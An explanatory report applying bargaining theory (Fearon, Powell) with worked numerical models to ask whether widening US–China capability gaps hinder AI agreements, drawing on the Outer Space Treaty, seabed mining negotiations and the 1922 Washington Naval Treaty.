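# Do AI agreements become harder to reach as power gaps between states grow?

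## The question and the bargaining theory it rests on

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a bargain between governments about how they will build, test or use AI systems. Most proposals concern the United States and China and address dangers that neither government can remove alone: an accident or misuse whose harm crosses borders, a loss of human control over very capable systems, or a war that begins because one government fears what the other is about to build. Rivals have made similar bargains in other fields. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, Gan (2026) lists the American–Soviet limits on strategic arms among the precedents and notes that such treaties are rare.

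An AI agreement would be between unequal states. The leader is ahead in the capability that the agreement would limit. The trailing state is behind, but strong enough that a deal without it would be worth little. The capability gap is the distance between their best systems, which analysts usually measure in months. Analysts disagree about how a growing gap affects the chances of reaching an agreement.

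One camp holds that states accept limits most readily while nobody knows who will lead, a view this report calls the veil argument. A government that might end up ahead or behind wants rules it could live with in either position. Scholars call this situation a veil of uncertainty. A widening gap removes that uncertainty. The leader can see that a limit would hurt it more than its rival, the trailing state can see that a freeze would keep it in second place, and the chance of an agreement disappears.

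The leverage argument, by contrast, is that a wider power gap makes agreement easier. Equal states can bargain indefinitely, but a dominant state can make refusal so unattractive that the weaker one signs (an imposed agreement), or gain its consent by offering a benefit in another field (a side payment). If so, a leading state that wants a treaty should want a longer lead. Under some American proposals, the United States would widen its lead before negotiating.

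The answer depends a good deal on what counts as an agreement, because a growing power gap could prevent a pause in AI development without affecting a hotline. A hotline on which two governments report AI incidents takes no capability away from either, so the gap should matter little. Shared testing, in which experts from both sides examine systems for dangerous abilities, reveals some information about how capable those systems are, which a state with a secret lead or a secret weakness may dislike. A capability limit caps what either side may train or deploy, and the leader reaches the cap first. A pause stops the development of stronger systems altogether. In the verified pause that Gan describes, each government declares its compute (the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI systems), inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

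### Size, trend and certainty

Talk of a "growing power gap" conflates three quantities that can change independently. The size of the gap is how far one side leads today, for example by six months. Its trend is whether that lead is growing toward twelve months or shrinking toward two. Certainty describes the governments' beliefs, specifically how sure they are about who will end up ahead.

States can be nearly certain who will end up ahead even when the lead is short, if everyone expects small leads to compound. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, takes this possibility seriously. States can also be in real doubt when the lead is long, if the trailing state is catching up fast or might happen on a cheaper method. The veil argument is about how certain states are of the outcome, and the leverage argument is about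 the size of the lead. Neither has much to do with how the lead is changing, which in bargaining theory does the most to prevent agreement.

### The bargaining range

The theory comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments that know war is costly fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. A very simple model captures this puzzle, and it also applies to negotiations over AI if we replace "war" with "whatever happens when the talks fail".

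Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If talks fail, A wins the prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A also loses an amount a and B loses an amount b, both above zero and in the same units as the prize. A state's outside option is what it expects to get if talks fail, which is p − a for A and 1 − p − b for B.

Suppose a deal gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. A prefers the deal to failure when x is above p − a. B prefers it when 1 − x is above 1 − p − b, which means x is below p + b. Both therefore prefer any x between p − a and p + b to failure. The width of this bargaining range is (p + b) − (p − a), or a + b, so it does not depend on the odds, p.

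Suppose a and b are both 0.1. When the sides are equal, p is 0.5 and the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, with an equal split in the middle. When A is the strong favourite, with p at 0.8, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. This range is just as wide, but an equal split falls outside it, because A expects 0.7 from failure and has no reason to sign for 0.5.

| A's chance of winning (p) | Shares for A that both prefer to failure | Width | Does an equal split fit? |
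|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.85 to 1 | 0.15 | No |
| 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 | No |

The range shrinks in the bottom rows but does not vanish. Neither side can hold more than the whole prize, so the range stops at 1, as in Fearon's proof. At p = 0.95, B's expected payoff from failure is negative, so it would accept any terms. At p = 1, A will give up at most 0.1, because a deal saves it only its own cost of 0.1.

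A static gap therefore changes the terms of a deal but still leaves room for one, which is a problem for the simple form of both arguments. If the trailing state insists on parity, a large gap will block the agreement, but only because of that insistence. A leader doesn't need dominance to get a deal, because a bargaining range also exists at even odds, though dominance does get it better terms. A large gap clearly removes only the convenience of equal limits. Nobody has to calculate equal limits, and both governments can defend them at home, whereas a treaty that gives one side 0.78 is harder to explain.

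### Why talks fail when a deal exists

If there is always a range of deals both governments would accept, one possible reason they fail to agree is private information. Each government knows more than the other about its own strength and willingness to bear losses, and each has a motive to misrepresent them to get better terms.

Suppose each side privately estimates its chance of winning at 65 percent. The estimates add up to 130 percent, so at least one is too high. If failure would cost each side 0.1 of the prize, each demands at least 0.55 of it, and the two demands total 1.1, more than the whole prize. If each side instead estimated its chance at 55 percent, each would accept 0.45 and they could settle. In general, the bargaining range disappears when the sum of the estimates exceeds 100 percent by more than the combined costs of failure.

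This differs from the ignorance behind the veil. Two governments that both put the odds at fifty-fifty are uncertain about the future but agree on the odds, so their bargaining range is intact. If each government instead feels confident of winning, the veil does not apply, even if a neutral observer would call the race a toss-up.

Fearon's example of the problem is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how good its reformed army was. Most historians think Japan would have compromised, but it could not convince Russia of what it knew, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and explaining the war plan would have ruined it.

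AI makes this worse, as Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025). Satellite pictures give a fair idea of a data centre's capacity but do not show which algorithms run inside it. A company that keeps its best models for internal use hides still more, though a few well-placed spies would help fill these gaps.

Even when two governments agree about the odds, talks can fail because one misjudges how much failure would hurt the other. Let p be 0.5 and A's cost 0.1, and let B's cost be either 0.05 or 0.3, with equal chances as far as A knows. A can ask for 0.55, which B will accept in both cases, or for 0.8, which B will accept only if its cost is high. Asking for 0.8 gives A 0.8 half the time and its outside option of 0.4 the other half. That averages 0.6, which is more than 0.55, so A asks for 0.8 and talks collapse half the time, although a deal was available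 in both cases. B cannot fix this by announcing that its cost is low, because it would say the same if its cost were high. In an AI negotiation, the hidden cost might be how much a government fears a catastrophe, which a frightened government has reason to conceal.

Sjöström and Baliga (2024) conclude that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides hold different information about the balance of power. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), a reply to Fearon, Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that which disputes end in war is partly a matter of chance.

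Some prizes are also hard to divide. If A can only get everything or nothing, its share is 1 or 0, and neither lies in the earlier range of 0.7 to 0.9. Being first to develop some decisive AI system might be such a prize. Fearon thought this explanation was logically sound but seldom applied in practice, because states can add side payments, link the dispute to other issues or draw lots.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that an indivisible prize is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would like fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it. If A would win a fight 80 percent of the time, the two sides could instead hold a lottery that gives A the prize with the same probability. A would then expect 0.8 instead of the 0.7 it gets from fighting, and B would expect 0.2 instead of 0.1. The deal fails because the loser of the lottery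 can refuse to hand over the prize and fight anyway.

Shifting power produces the most important form of this problem. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks a rising one because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, rather than because it fears a later attack, as the usual account holds. In 1914, German leaders saw Russia growing stronger. Russia might have liked to promise that it would never push too hard in the Balkans, but the promise was not worth proposing because everyone could see that a stronger Russia would break it. This problem can arise even when neither side misreads the other.

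Powell gives the exact condition. He measures the cost of a fight as a fraction d of the prize that the fighting destroys, so the bargaining range has width d at any odds. The prize arrives afresh in every period, like the yearly revenue of a province, and a fight settles who collects it from then on. One state's chance of winning is about to rise by an amount Δ. If both states care about the future almost as much as about the present, the deal breaks when

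Δ(1 − d) > d,

that is, when the shift in power is larger than the surplus that peace would save.

Suppose d is 0.2 and the rising state's chance of winning is 0.4 today. The declining state can fight now and expect 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, of each period's prize. If the rising state's chance is about to reach 0.5, it will later insist on at least 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. That leaves up to 0.60 for the declining state, which does better to wait. If the chance is about to reach 0.7, the rising state will later insist on at least 0.56, leaving at most 0.44. The declining state then does better to fight now, even though both states would accept a permanent equal split today. The break-even shift is an increase of 0.25 in the rising state's chance. A down payment can prevent war when the shift is slightly larger than that. If the states value each period at 90 percent of the one before, giving the declining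 state the whole of the first period's prize raises its average from 0.44 to about 0.50, just above the 0.48 it expects from fighting.

The condition depends on the shift in power and the surplus from agreement, but again not on the starting odds. This means a state that is far behind but no longer losing ground can be easier to reach an agreement with than one that is slightly ahead but declining.

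The direction of the shift in power determines which state is declining and what it is tempted to do. If the gap is widening, the trailing state is declining. It cannot lock in its current odds by staying in a race it is losing, so the mechanism applies to it only if it has a more drastic option, such as sabotage or force. Without one, it should want an early deal, even a poor one, as long as it believes the leader will keep to it. If the gap is narrowing, the leader is declining, and it can use its advantage while it lasts by speeding up its AI development.

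Chips and data centres complicate bargaining because states negotiate over them and also gain future bargaining strength from them, as they would from a mountain pass. Powell shows that small concessions of such assets need not prevent agreement, since each shifts the balance of power only a little. Negotiations can break down when a single concession shifts it abruptly, in his model by at least d/(1 − d), which is again 0.25. This is a reason to adjust chip quotas in steps and to avoid handing over a frontier model all at once.

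### When the alternative is an AI race

In an AI negotiation, the alternative to an agreement is usually a continued race, which differs from the war in Fearon's bargaining model in its costs and prize.

Some of the costs may fall on both sides whoever wins. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that could enforce the terms of an agreement, assumes that an uncoordinated race carries a significant risk of catastrophe for both sides, through malicious use, a great-power war or the loss of control over AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how leaders who do not understand the limits of their AI advisers could end up in such a war by relying on them too heavily in a crisis.

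Enough shared danger can make up for an unequal race by widening the bargaining range. If q is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing, and there are no other costs, Powell's formula applies with q in place of d. For a leader with p at 0.8, the range runs from 0.72 to 0.82 when q is 0.1, and from 0.48 to 0.88 when q is 0.4. The range again includes an equal split once q reaches 0.375, even though the leader is as far ahead as before. Similarly, in Gan's model, when both countries pause, the risk falls for each of them while their shares of control stay the same.

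The same danger also makes a deal more stable once it is signed. In the hardware paper's model, a state that defects restarts the race with a better chance of winning, but both states lose the reduction in risk. For two equal states that split the prize evenly, if q is 0.1, a head start that adds six percentage points to the defector's chance of winning is enough to make defecting worthwhile. If q is 0.4, the head start has to add more than 33 points.

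All of this depends on how far governments believe in q. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they will. It models a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry, and it argues that domination by an opponent is an immediate risk while harm from badly controlled AI is a prospective one. At ψ = 1, the two states' security scores always sum to zero, so no agreement about capability can make both better off. However, the formula has no term for a catastrophe, and adding one restores the surplus. Whether ministers take catastrophe into account depends on the particular government, and theory cannot settle it.

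The more troubling difference is the prize. The winner of an ordinary arms race gets a better position for a while. The winner of an AI race might get what Patell and Guest call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to secure its preferred outcomes through every lever of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. Nobody knows whether this is possible, and Patell and Guest themselves call it far from clear, but the belief that it is possible is enough to cause trouble for bargaining. Delaney thinks a country that alone built superintelligence would more likely than not gain such an advantage. A reader who had looked into the matter replied that the chance was below 10 percent, because almost none of the imagined weapons would reliably remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear arms.

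In Powell's example, a leader with such an advantage could take the whole prize while losing almost nothing, and the trailing state's future share would be whatever the leader chose to leave. Any outside option worth more than zero now would be better for the trailing state. The usual remedies fail too. Fearon observes that repeated dealings cannot stop two gunslingers from shooting each other, because one who is shot in the back has no later chance to retaliate. Delaney makes the same point about treaties, arguing that the rest of the world cannot punish a state it can no longer constrain. Patell and Guest add that even officials who make a promise sincerely may be replaced or change their minds once overwhelming power is within reach.

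A promise to share the winnings is therefore the weakest offer a leader can make. It would do better to offer a limit on the shift in power itself. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to restrain its own growth to avoid an attack. He interprets the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this. The equivalent in AI would be a capability limit or a pause, but either would create the risk of a breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limits. In Gan's model, the time left to respond to a breakout runs out faster when the two countries are more equal.

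The static model misses the effect of certainty. Patell and Guest find that credible reassurance is hardest when everyone is sure that the United States alone will obtain the new capabilities. It becomes easier if an adversary doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. An adversary that expects to catch up needs the reassurance to last only until it does. This also supports the veil argument, because doubt gives the trailing state less to fear, whether or not it makes the leader more generous. But both sides have to share the doubt. If it comes from secrecy, each government can still be confident in its own chances, and then each will again demand 0.55.

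## Rules for outer space and the seabed, before and after the leader was known

Economists first worked out the veil argument for national constitutions. In 1985 Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people with opposed interests can agree unanimously on rules more easily than on outcomes. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in milk price supports because he knows it will cost him money. He might support a general rule against political interference in prices, because he cannot easily tell whether he would gain or lose from it. The more cases a rule covers and the longer it lasts, the harder it is for him to tell, and the more reason he has to choose a rule he could accept in any position.

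This differs from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles of justice while imagining that they do not know who they are. Brennan and Buchanan's farmer knows who he is and wants what is best for himself, but he is wary of large losses. Almost everyone would reject a plan to pick one member of their community at random to decide who goes to prison, even though they would all have an equal chance of being picked, because the harm of being subject to someone else's arbitrary power far outweighs the benefit of holding it.

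The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to states in *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), crediting Brennan and Buchanan. In *The Study of International Regimes*, Levy, Young and Zürn review research on regimes, which are agreed sets of rules for one field of international affairs. They describe states bargaining toward consensus with only imperfect information about the possible payoffs. They report that recent studies gave little support to the theory that regimes depend on a dominant state, though they accept that a dominant state sometimes supplies the rules. They suggest that rough parity might help, but only as an idea worth considering.

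One objection is that real negotiators know too much about where their states stand. States usually know whether they are rich and which of their industries are ahead. *Magna Carta Club*, a blog post by a lecturer in public choice economics, disputes Buchanan's view, arguing that most constitutional rules permanently lock in existing political advantages.

The effect of uncertainty also depends on what governments are uncertain about. Helm (1998), in *International Cooperation Behind the Veil of Uncertainty*, studied governments that negotiate over acid rain without knowing even their own costs and benefits, and in his two-country example this ignorance helped them cooperate. But Finus and Pintassilgo (2013), in *The role of uncertainty and learning*, observe that uncertainty about environmental problems often gives governments an excuse to do nothing. Similarly, a government that doubts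 AI is dangerous can put off talks. The veil argument depends on governments that accept the danger and are unsure only whether they will win the race, since they have a reason to insure themselves against losing.

### How shared doubt makes room for a deal

In Fearon's bargaining model, the range of deals both sides would accept comes from what they would lose if bargaining failed, and it is equally wide whatever each side's odds of winning. A deal can also insure states against losing, which widens the range by an amount that depends on the odds.

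Suppose failure costs nothing and the winner of the race takes a prize worth 1. Each state values a share at its square root, so half the prize is worth about 0.71 to it. It cares more about getting the first half than the second. A state that wins with probability p expects a value of p from racing, because it gets 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. It will accept a share s if √s is at least p, which means that s is at least p². Its rival wins with probability 1 − p, so it needs at least (1 − p)² for itself and will let the first state have up to 1 − (1 − p)². The width of the bargaining range is

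1 − (1 − p)² − p² = 2p(1 − p).

| First state's chance of winning (p) | Shares for it that both accept | Width | Does an equal split fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.49 to 0.91 | 0.42 | Yes, just |
| 0.8 | 0.64 to 0.96 | 0.32 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0.18 | No |
| 1 | 1 only | 0 | No |

In its simplest form, the veil argument says that the gains from insurance shrink as the winner becomes more certain, and disappear once the winner is known.

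Overconfidence on both sides can eliminate this bargaining range, as it can in Fearon's model. If each state thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, each demands at least 0.64 of the prize, and no deal is possible because the demands total 1.28. A deal requires the squares of the two estimates to add up to no more than 1. Two slightly overconfident states can therefore still reach a deal, since states that each put their chances at 0.7 would each accept 0.49.

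The result also depends on the states disliking risk. Suppose second place is nearly worthless to them, so that they value a share at its square instead of its square root. At even odds, each then demands a share of √0.5, or about 0.71, and they cannot agree even though they are equally uncertain about who will lead. Governments that see AI as a contest for supremacy may value shares this way.

### Deals made before advanced AI arrives

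The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for early collaboration in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he thinks starting early is good because nobody yet knows who will benefit most, but hard because few people yet think the project is important. He therefore suggests beginning with a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

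One member of the reading group replied that everyone would support such a principle beforehand, but that whoever gained an advantage would then be unlikely to share it. Bostrom himself raises another weakness in his argument. He thinks people may compromise over resources more easily than expected because each extra unit is worth less to them than the last, but that this may be less true in future, for example if resources could extend their lives. The curve in the model would then be straighter, and insurance would be worth less.

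Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the argument to the United States and China. They would agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knew which of them would otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the essay's example, the winner of the race gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1, and each government values every tenfold increase equally. At even odds, each would accept as little as a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble. Giving both sides that minimum leaves a surplus of 98 percent of the total. The surplus falls to 60.2 percent when one side's chance of winning is 0.9 and to 8.8 percent when it is 0.99.

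These governments fear losing much more than those in the square-root model, so the likely winner will accept an equal split even when its chance of winning is higher. An equal split stays acceptable to both sides until one side's chance of winning passes about 92 percent, compared with about 71 percent in the square-root model.

Forethought also argues that waiting is harmful even when one state is already ahead. In the square-root model, the range has a width of 0.32 when p is 0.8. Suppose a year of news will move p to either 0.6 or 1, with equal chances. The width will then be either 0.48 or 0, which averages 0.24. The race may become closer, but on average waiting leaves less to gain from a deal. An expected trend doesn't change this, because two rational governments with the same information would already have included it in today's odds.

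The leader may still want to wait. In Forethought's example, if the two sides always divide the surplus in the same proportions, the trailing state prefers an early deal and the leader has a reason to hold out. The trailing state can overcome this by offering the leader more of the surplus. In the square-root model, the leader has no such reason. The midpoint of its range is always p, so a leader that expects to settle there would only be gambling with its share by waiting.

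Forethought acknowledges that its calculation assumes both governments agree on the odds and both expect one side to win outright without a deal. The deal also faces the commitment problem. The essay considers having the two powers grow in step and retaliate against small violations, but the decisive technology might be easy to build up in secret. It also considers AI systems that would enforce the terms even against the state that built them, but the other state might struggle to verify what those systems were really doing.

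A shorter-term agreement would require less of both sides. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one side is stronger when an AI deal comes up for renewal, the new terms will reflect its strength, and both sides may race to improve their positions before then. The other main concern in the essay is that people will sign before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums. Forethought is unsure whether a deal between great powers could be enforced, but is more hopeful than not.

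### The Moon before anyone had landed

The Outer Space Treaty is the obvious historical case for the veil argument. It opened for signature on 27 January 1967, two and a half years before the first people landed on the Moon. Article II bars states from claiming sovereignty over any part of outer space or any celestial body, whether by use, occupation or any other means. Article IV bars them from placing nuclear weapons in orbit or building military bases on the Moon.

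The race to the Moon was still open when the Outer Space Treaty was signed on 27 January 1967. Soviet probes had been the first to hit the Moon, in 1959, and the first to make a soft landing, in February 1966. American crews had made the first docking in orbit and the longest flight. On the evening of the signing, a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. On 24 April the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when Soyuz 1 crashed, and the next day the US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to none.

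The UN General Assembly had also adopted the ban on claims as a principle before the treaty, in December 1961. This was eight months after Yuri Gagarin's flight, when the Soviet Union led in human spaceflight. The Soviet Union could not be sure of keeping its lead and accepted a rule that applied equally to all states, as the veil argument predicts.

The 1966 negotiations provide some further support. The American and Soviet drafts both ruled out national claims to celestial bodies, so the two governments had little to settle on that point. But they argued for months about tracking stations, where everyone knew the United States was ahead. It had a worldwide network of stations on foreign soil, and the Soviet Union did not. The Soviet Union wanted any country that gave tracking facilities to one space power to offer the same to the others. The United States refused, and under the compromise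 in Article X, host countries consider such requests on an equal basis but remain free to negotiate the terms.

But the superpowers also wanted tracking stations in 1966, and neither had any practical use for lunar territory. Their most valuable activity in space was photographing each other's military sites. President Johnson said in March 1967 that the knowledge gained from space photography alone was worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme. The treaty doesn't restrict spy satellites or missiles that pass through space on the way to a target. It bans bombs in orbit, but military planners had little need for them because missiles on the ground were cheaper and easier to control.

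Low stakes therefore explain the treaty at least as well as uncertainty about who would lead. The negotiators also had a model to copy, since the Antarctic Treaty had already frozen territorial claims on another expensive and empty place. The Moon case shows that rivals can agree on equal rules before they know who will win, but it is weak evidence that they would do so for something they badly wanted, as many officials now want AI.

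The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committed its members to set up an international regime for mining them once mining became feasible. By then the United States had landed six crews on the Moon. It stayed out of the agreement, as a known leader might, but so did the Soviet Union, which had lost the race. In 2015 Congress gave American citizens the right to own what they extract in space, on the theory that this involves no claim of sovereignty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had left open whether such ownership was allowed, so the United States, which had the strongest space industry, could decide for itself.

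### The seabed after the miners had gone to work

States seem to have learned who would lead in seabed mining partway through negotiating the law of the sea. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the deep seabed should belong to mankind as a whole. Parts of it are covered with nodules, lumps of rock that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt, and some experts then expected mining them to be very profitable. In December 1970 the General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind, by 108 votes to none with 14 abstentions. The United States voted in favour.

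It did so even though the United States already looked likely to lead in seabed mining. That same year an American company, Deepsea Ventures, tested mining equipment in the Atlantic. But nobody knew how much the nodules were worth or what "common heritage" would mean in practice. American officials thought it would allow private companies to mine under international licences. Many developing countries took it to mean an international body that would control the resources and do the mining itself.

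Washington cared about navigation as well as minerals. The US Navy wanted to stop coastal states from extending their claims further out to sea, because such claims could restrict the movement of its ships. In May 1970 President Nixon proposed that all states renounce their claims to seabed resources beyond a depth of 200 metres and treat those resources as a common heritage. International rules for the seabed were one of the concessions the United States offered to get a treaty that would protect navigation.

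The conference that had to turn the principle into rules met from 1973 to 1982, while mining technology advanced. In 1974 Deepsea Ventures claimed a mining site in the Pacific and asked the US government to protect it. In 1976 US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger proposed a compromise: a company would propose two sites, mine one and leave the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, an international mining company. He also offered to help finance the Enterprise. In 1978 a consortium with an American partner lifted several hundred tonnes of nodules from more than 5,000 metres down. In 1980 Congress passed a law allowing American companies to mine under national licences until a treaty took effect for the United States, which gave the country a better alternative to joining one.

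In April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it. President Reagan objected to the compulsory sale of mining technology, the limits on production and the lack of a guaranteed American seat on the decision-making body. He also objected to a review procedure that could bind the United States to amendments it had rejected. Each of these would have hurt a state with advanced mining companies more than a state without them, as the veil argument would lead us to expect.

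The timing fits less well. American companies were among the leaders throughout the late 1970s, yet President Carter's negotiators kept working on a compromise. By August 1980 their chief, Elliot Richardson, thought they were close to a treaty the United States could accept. Then Reagan won the election, ordered a review of the text and replaced the senior negotiators. His officials disliked the idea of an international authority rationing production and feared the precedent it would set elsewhere. Meanwhile, metal prices were weak and profitable mining looked further off, which should have made the mining terms matter less.

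Among other countries with a stake in seabed mining, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the convention, while France and Japan signed. Being ahead in seabed mining gave a government reasons to dislike the mining terms, and American companies had complained about them well before 1981. But ideology better explains why Washington gave up on the talks when it did. The United States also gave up fairly little by refusing. Reagan announced in 1983 that it would follow the convention's navigation rules as existing law, so he could get most of what the Navy wanted without accepting the mining terms.

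The next round of talks supports the leverage argument. By November 1993 enough states had ratified the convention for it to take effect a year later. Nearly all of them were developing countries, and without the industrial states the new seabed authority would have had little money and few companies capable of mining. The agreement reached in July 1994 removed the production limits and the requirement to transfer technology, and member states no longer had to fund the Enterprise's first mine. It also reserved a seat on the authority's council for the state with the largest economy, which was the United States, and let small groups of states with common interests block decisions. The General Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions.

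The trailing states accepted these terms partly because their alternatives were so poor. They were also giving up less than they would have in 1982, since commercial mining now looked decades away and many of their governments had lost faith in state-run industry. The states reached an agreement despite the gap in technology and money, but the gap shifted the terms heavily in the leaders' favor.

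The 1970 declaration did not protect the trailing states from this, because it settled a principle and left the division of benefits for later. Bostrom's common good principle would have the same weakness. The deal Forethought describes would have to set the shares while the outcome was still uncertain, which is much harder to negotiate.

The United States has not joined, even on the rewritten terms. President Clinton's government signed the agreement in 1994 and sent it to the Senate with the convention, but the Senate has never voted on either. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under the 1980 law, including in areas beyond any country's jurisdiction.

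## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922: a leader in shipbuilding power accepts limits

In 1921, sixty years before it rejected the seabed convention, the United States offered to limit the warships it was best placed to build. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington that November by proposing to scrap every capital ship the country had under construction. Capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers, were the largest warships of the time. The United States had the world's largest economy, and British planners expected it to have the strongest fleet within a few years. The treaty of February 1922 instead gave it equality with Britain in capital ships and an advantage of five to three over Japan.

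### A lead that was still under construction

Congress had approved the ten battleships and six battle cruisers in August 1916, when both sides in the First World War were disregarding American interests at sea. The programme was meant to give the country a navy as strong as any in the world. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) also describes it as leverage for President Woodrow Wilson, who wanted Britain to accept the League of Nations and share leadership of the postwar order. Japan, which had regarded the United States as a potential enemy since 1907, planned a front-line fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers.

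In 1921 most of this strength did not yet exist. The American programme had produced one finished ship, and Britain still had the larger fleet. But the British Admiralty forecast that by 1928 the United States would have 24 modern capital ships and Japan would have finished its 16, while Britain would have completed only 13 since the battle of Jutland in 1916. British planners had little doubt that the United States would take the lead.

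### Hughes's offer and the final limits

Hughes named the ships that each country should give up. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, this surprised the other delegations and gave him the initiative. He argued that one building programme always led to another, so governments had to end the competition instead of regulating it. He proposed that nobody start a new capital ship for at least ten years. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) put American spending on the fifteen unfinished ships at over $330 million.

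| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ships to give up | 15 (618,000 tons) | 4 (172,000 tons) | 7 (289,100 tons) |
| Older ships to scrap | 15 (227,740 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) |
| Total tonnage given up | 845,740 | 583,375 | 448,928 |
| Capital ships kept under the offer | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Tonnage limit in the final treaty | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |

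The United States would give up more new tonnage than Britain and Japan combined. Japan would also abandon eight ships it had not yet started building.

Hughes based the shares on existing strength, including the work already done on unfinished ships, which favoured states with large building programmes. France asked for 350,000 tons, slightly more than Japan, but it had no major programme under way and could not afford one. It settled for 175,000 tons, the same as Italy. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) concludes from the conference that a state's capacity to produce weapons matters as well as its existing forces, and the French case supports this.

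The final treaty stayed close to the offer. Japan insisted on keeping the battleship *Mutsu*, which it had hurried to complete, so the United States finished two more ships and Britain built two new ones. The limits rose from the proposed 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan to 525,000 and 315,000. The treaty also limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16 inches (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). It capped the size of individual cruisers but not their number.

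### What each government expected without a deal

President Warren Harding had campaigned for a big navy, but opposition at home made it doubtful that Congress would pay to finish the 1916 programme. If his rivals accepted the offer, he would save money and avoid a race. If they refused, they would take the blame, and Congress would be more likely to fund the ships. A month before the conference, Harding told a journalist that he would talk sweetly at first and then, if the other powers did not agree, race them. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, an American delegate, did not believe that either Britain or Japan would accept.

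The United States sacrificed less than the tonnage suggests, because it could afford the fleet it gave up but might not have paid for it. The political analyst Bruce Berkowitz goes further, arguing that domestic politics would have prevented a battleship race anyway, which may have made the treaty irrelevant. In contrast, Maurer argues in his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer that almost nobody at the time expected such deep cuts. The US Navy's General Board wanted any agreement to let it finish the 1916 ships. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, assumed that an agreement would allow this, and Britain was resigned to building at least eight ships in response.

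Maurer's argument is stronger. Some of the American ships were more than 80 percent complete, and Congress would have found it hard to abandon them while Japan kept building. Without a treaty, a smaller naval race was therefore more likely than no race at all.

Britain's alternative to a treaty was a naval race that it probably could not win. The Admiralty's projections showed that the United States could stay ahead, and Britain owed American lenders a huge war debt. In December 1920 Prime Minister David Lloyd George told his defence committee that the decision to compete with the United States would be the biggest since 1914. He still meant to compete if talks failed. Britain could also have renewed its alliance with Japan.

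Japanese naval leaders considered several possible outcomes, from completing their whole programme to freezing the world's fleets at their existing size. They would accept any of these if Japan had at least 70 percent of American strength in capital ships. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, saw an advantage in mutual limits because they would also shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, agreed. The encyclopaedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes him as calling the agreement "a treaty to restrict the other parties."

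### Did the widening gap make a freeze easier to accept?

In Britain's case it probably did. In the spring of 1919 Lloyd George sought a naval agreement that would keep Britain first, and he threatened to withhold support for the League of Nations to get it. The British and American governments could not agree on the relative size of their navies, and a special mission to Washington later that year also failed. Britain had meanwhile cancelled three large warships, hoping the Americans would slow down too, but they kept building. By the end of 1921 Lloyd George's government was willing to accept equality in capital ships.

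Britain also wanted to save money, and would have even if the gap had been steady. But it was already short of money in 1919, when it was still asking for superiority. Since then, the American ships had come much closer to completion.

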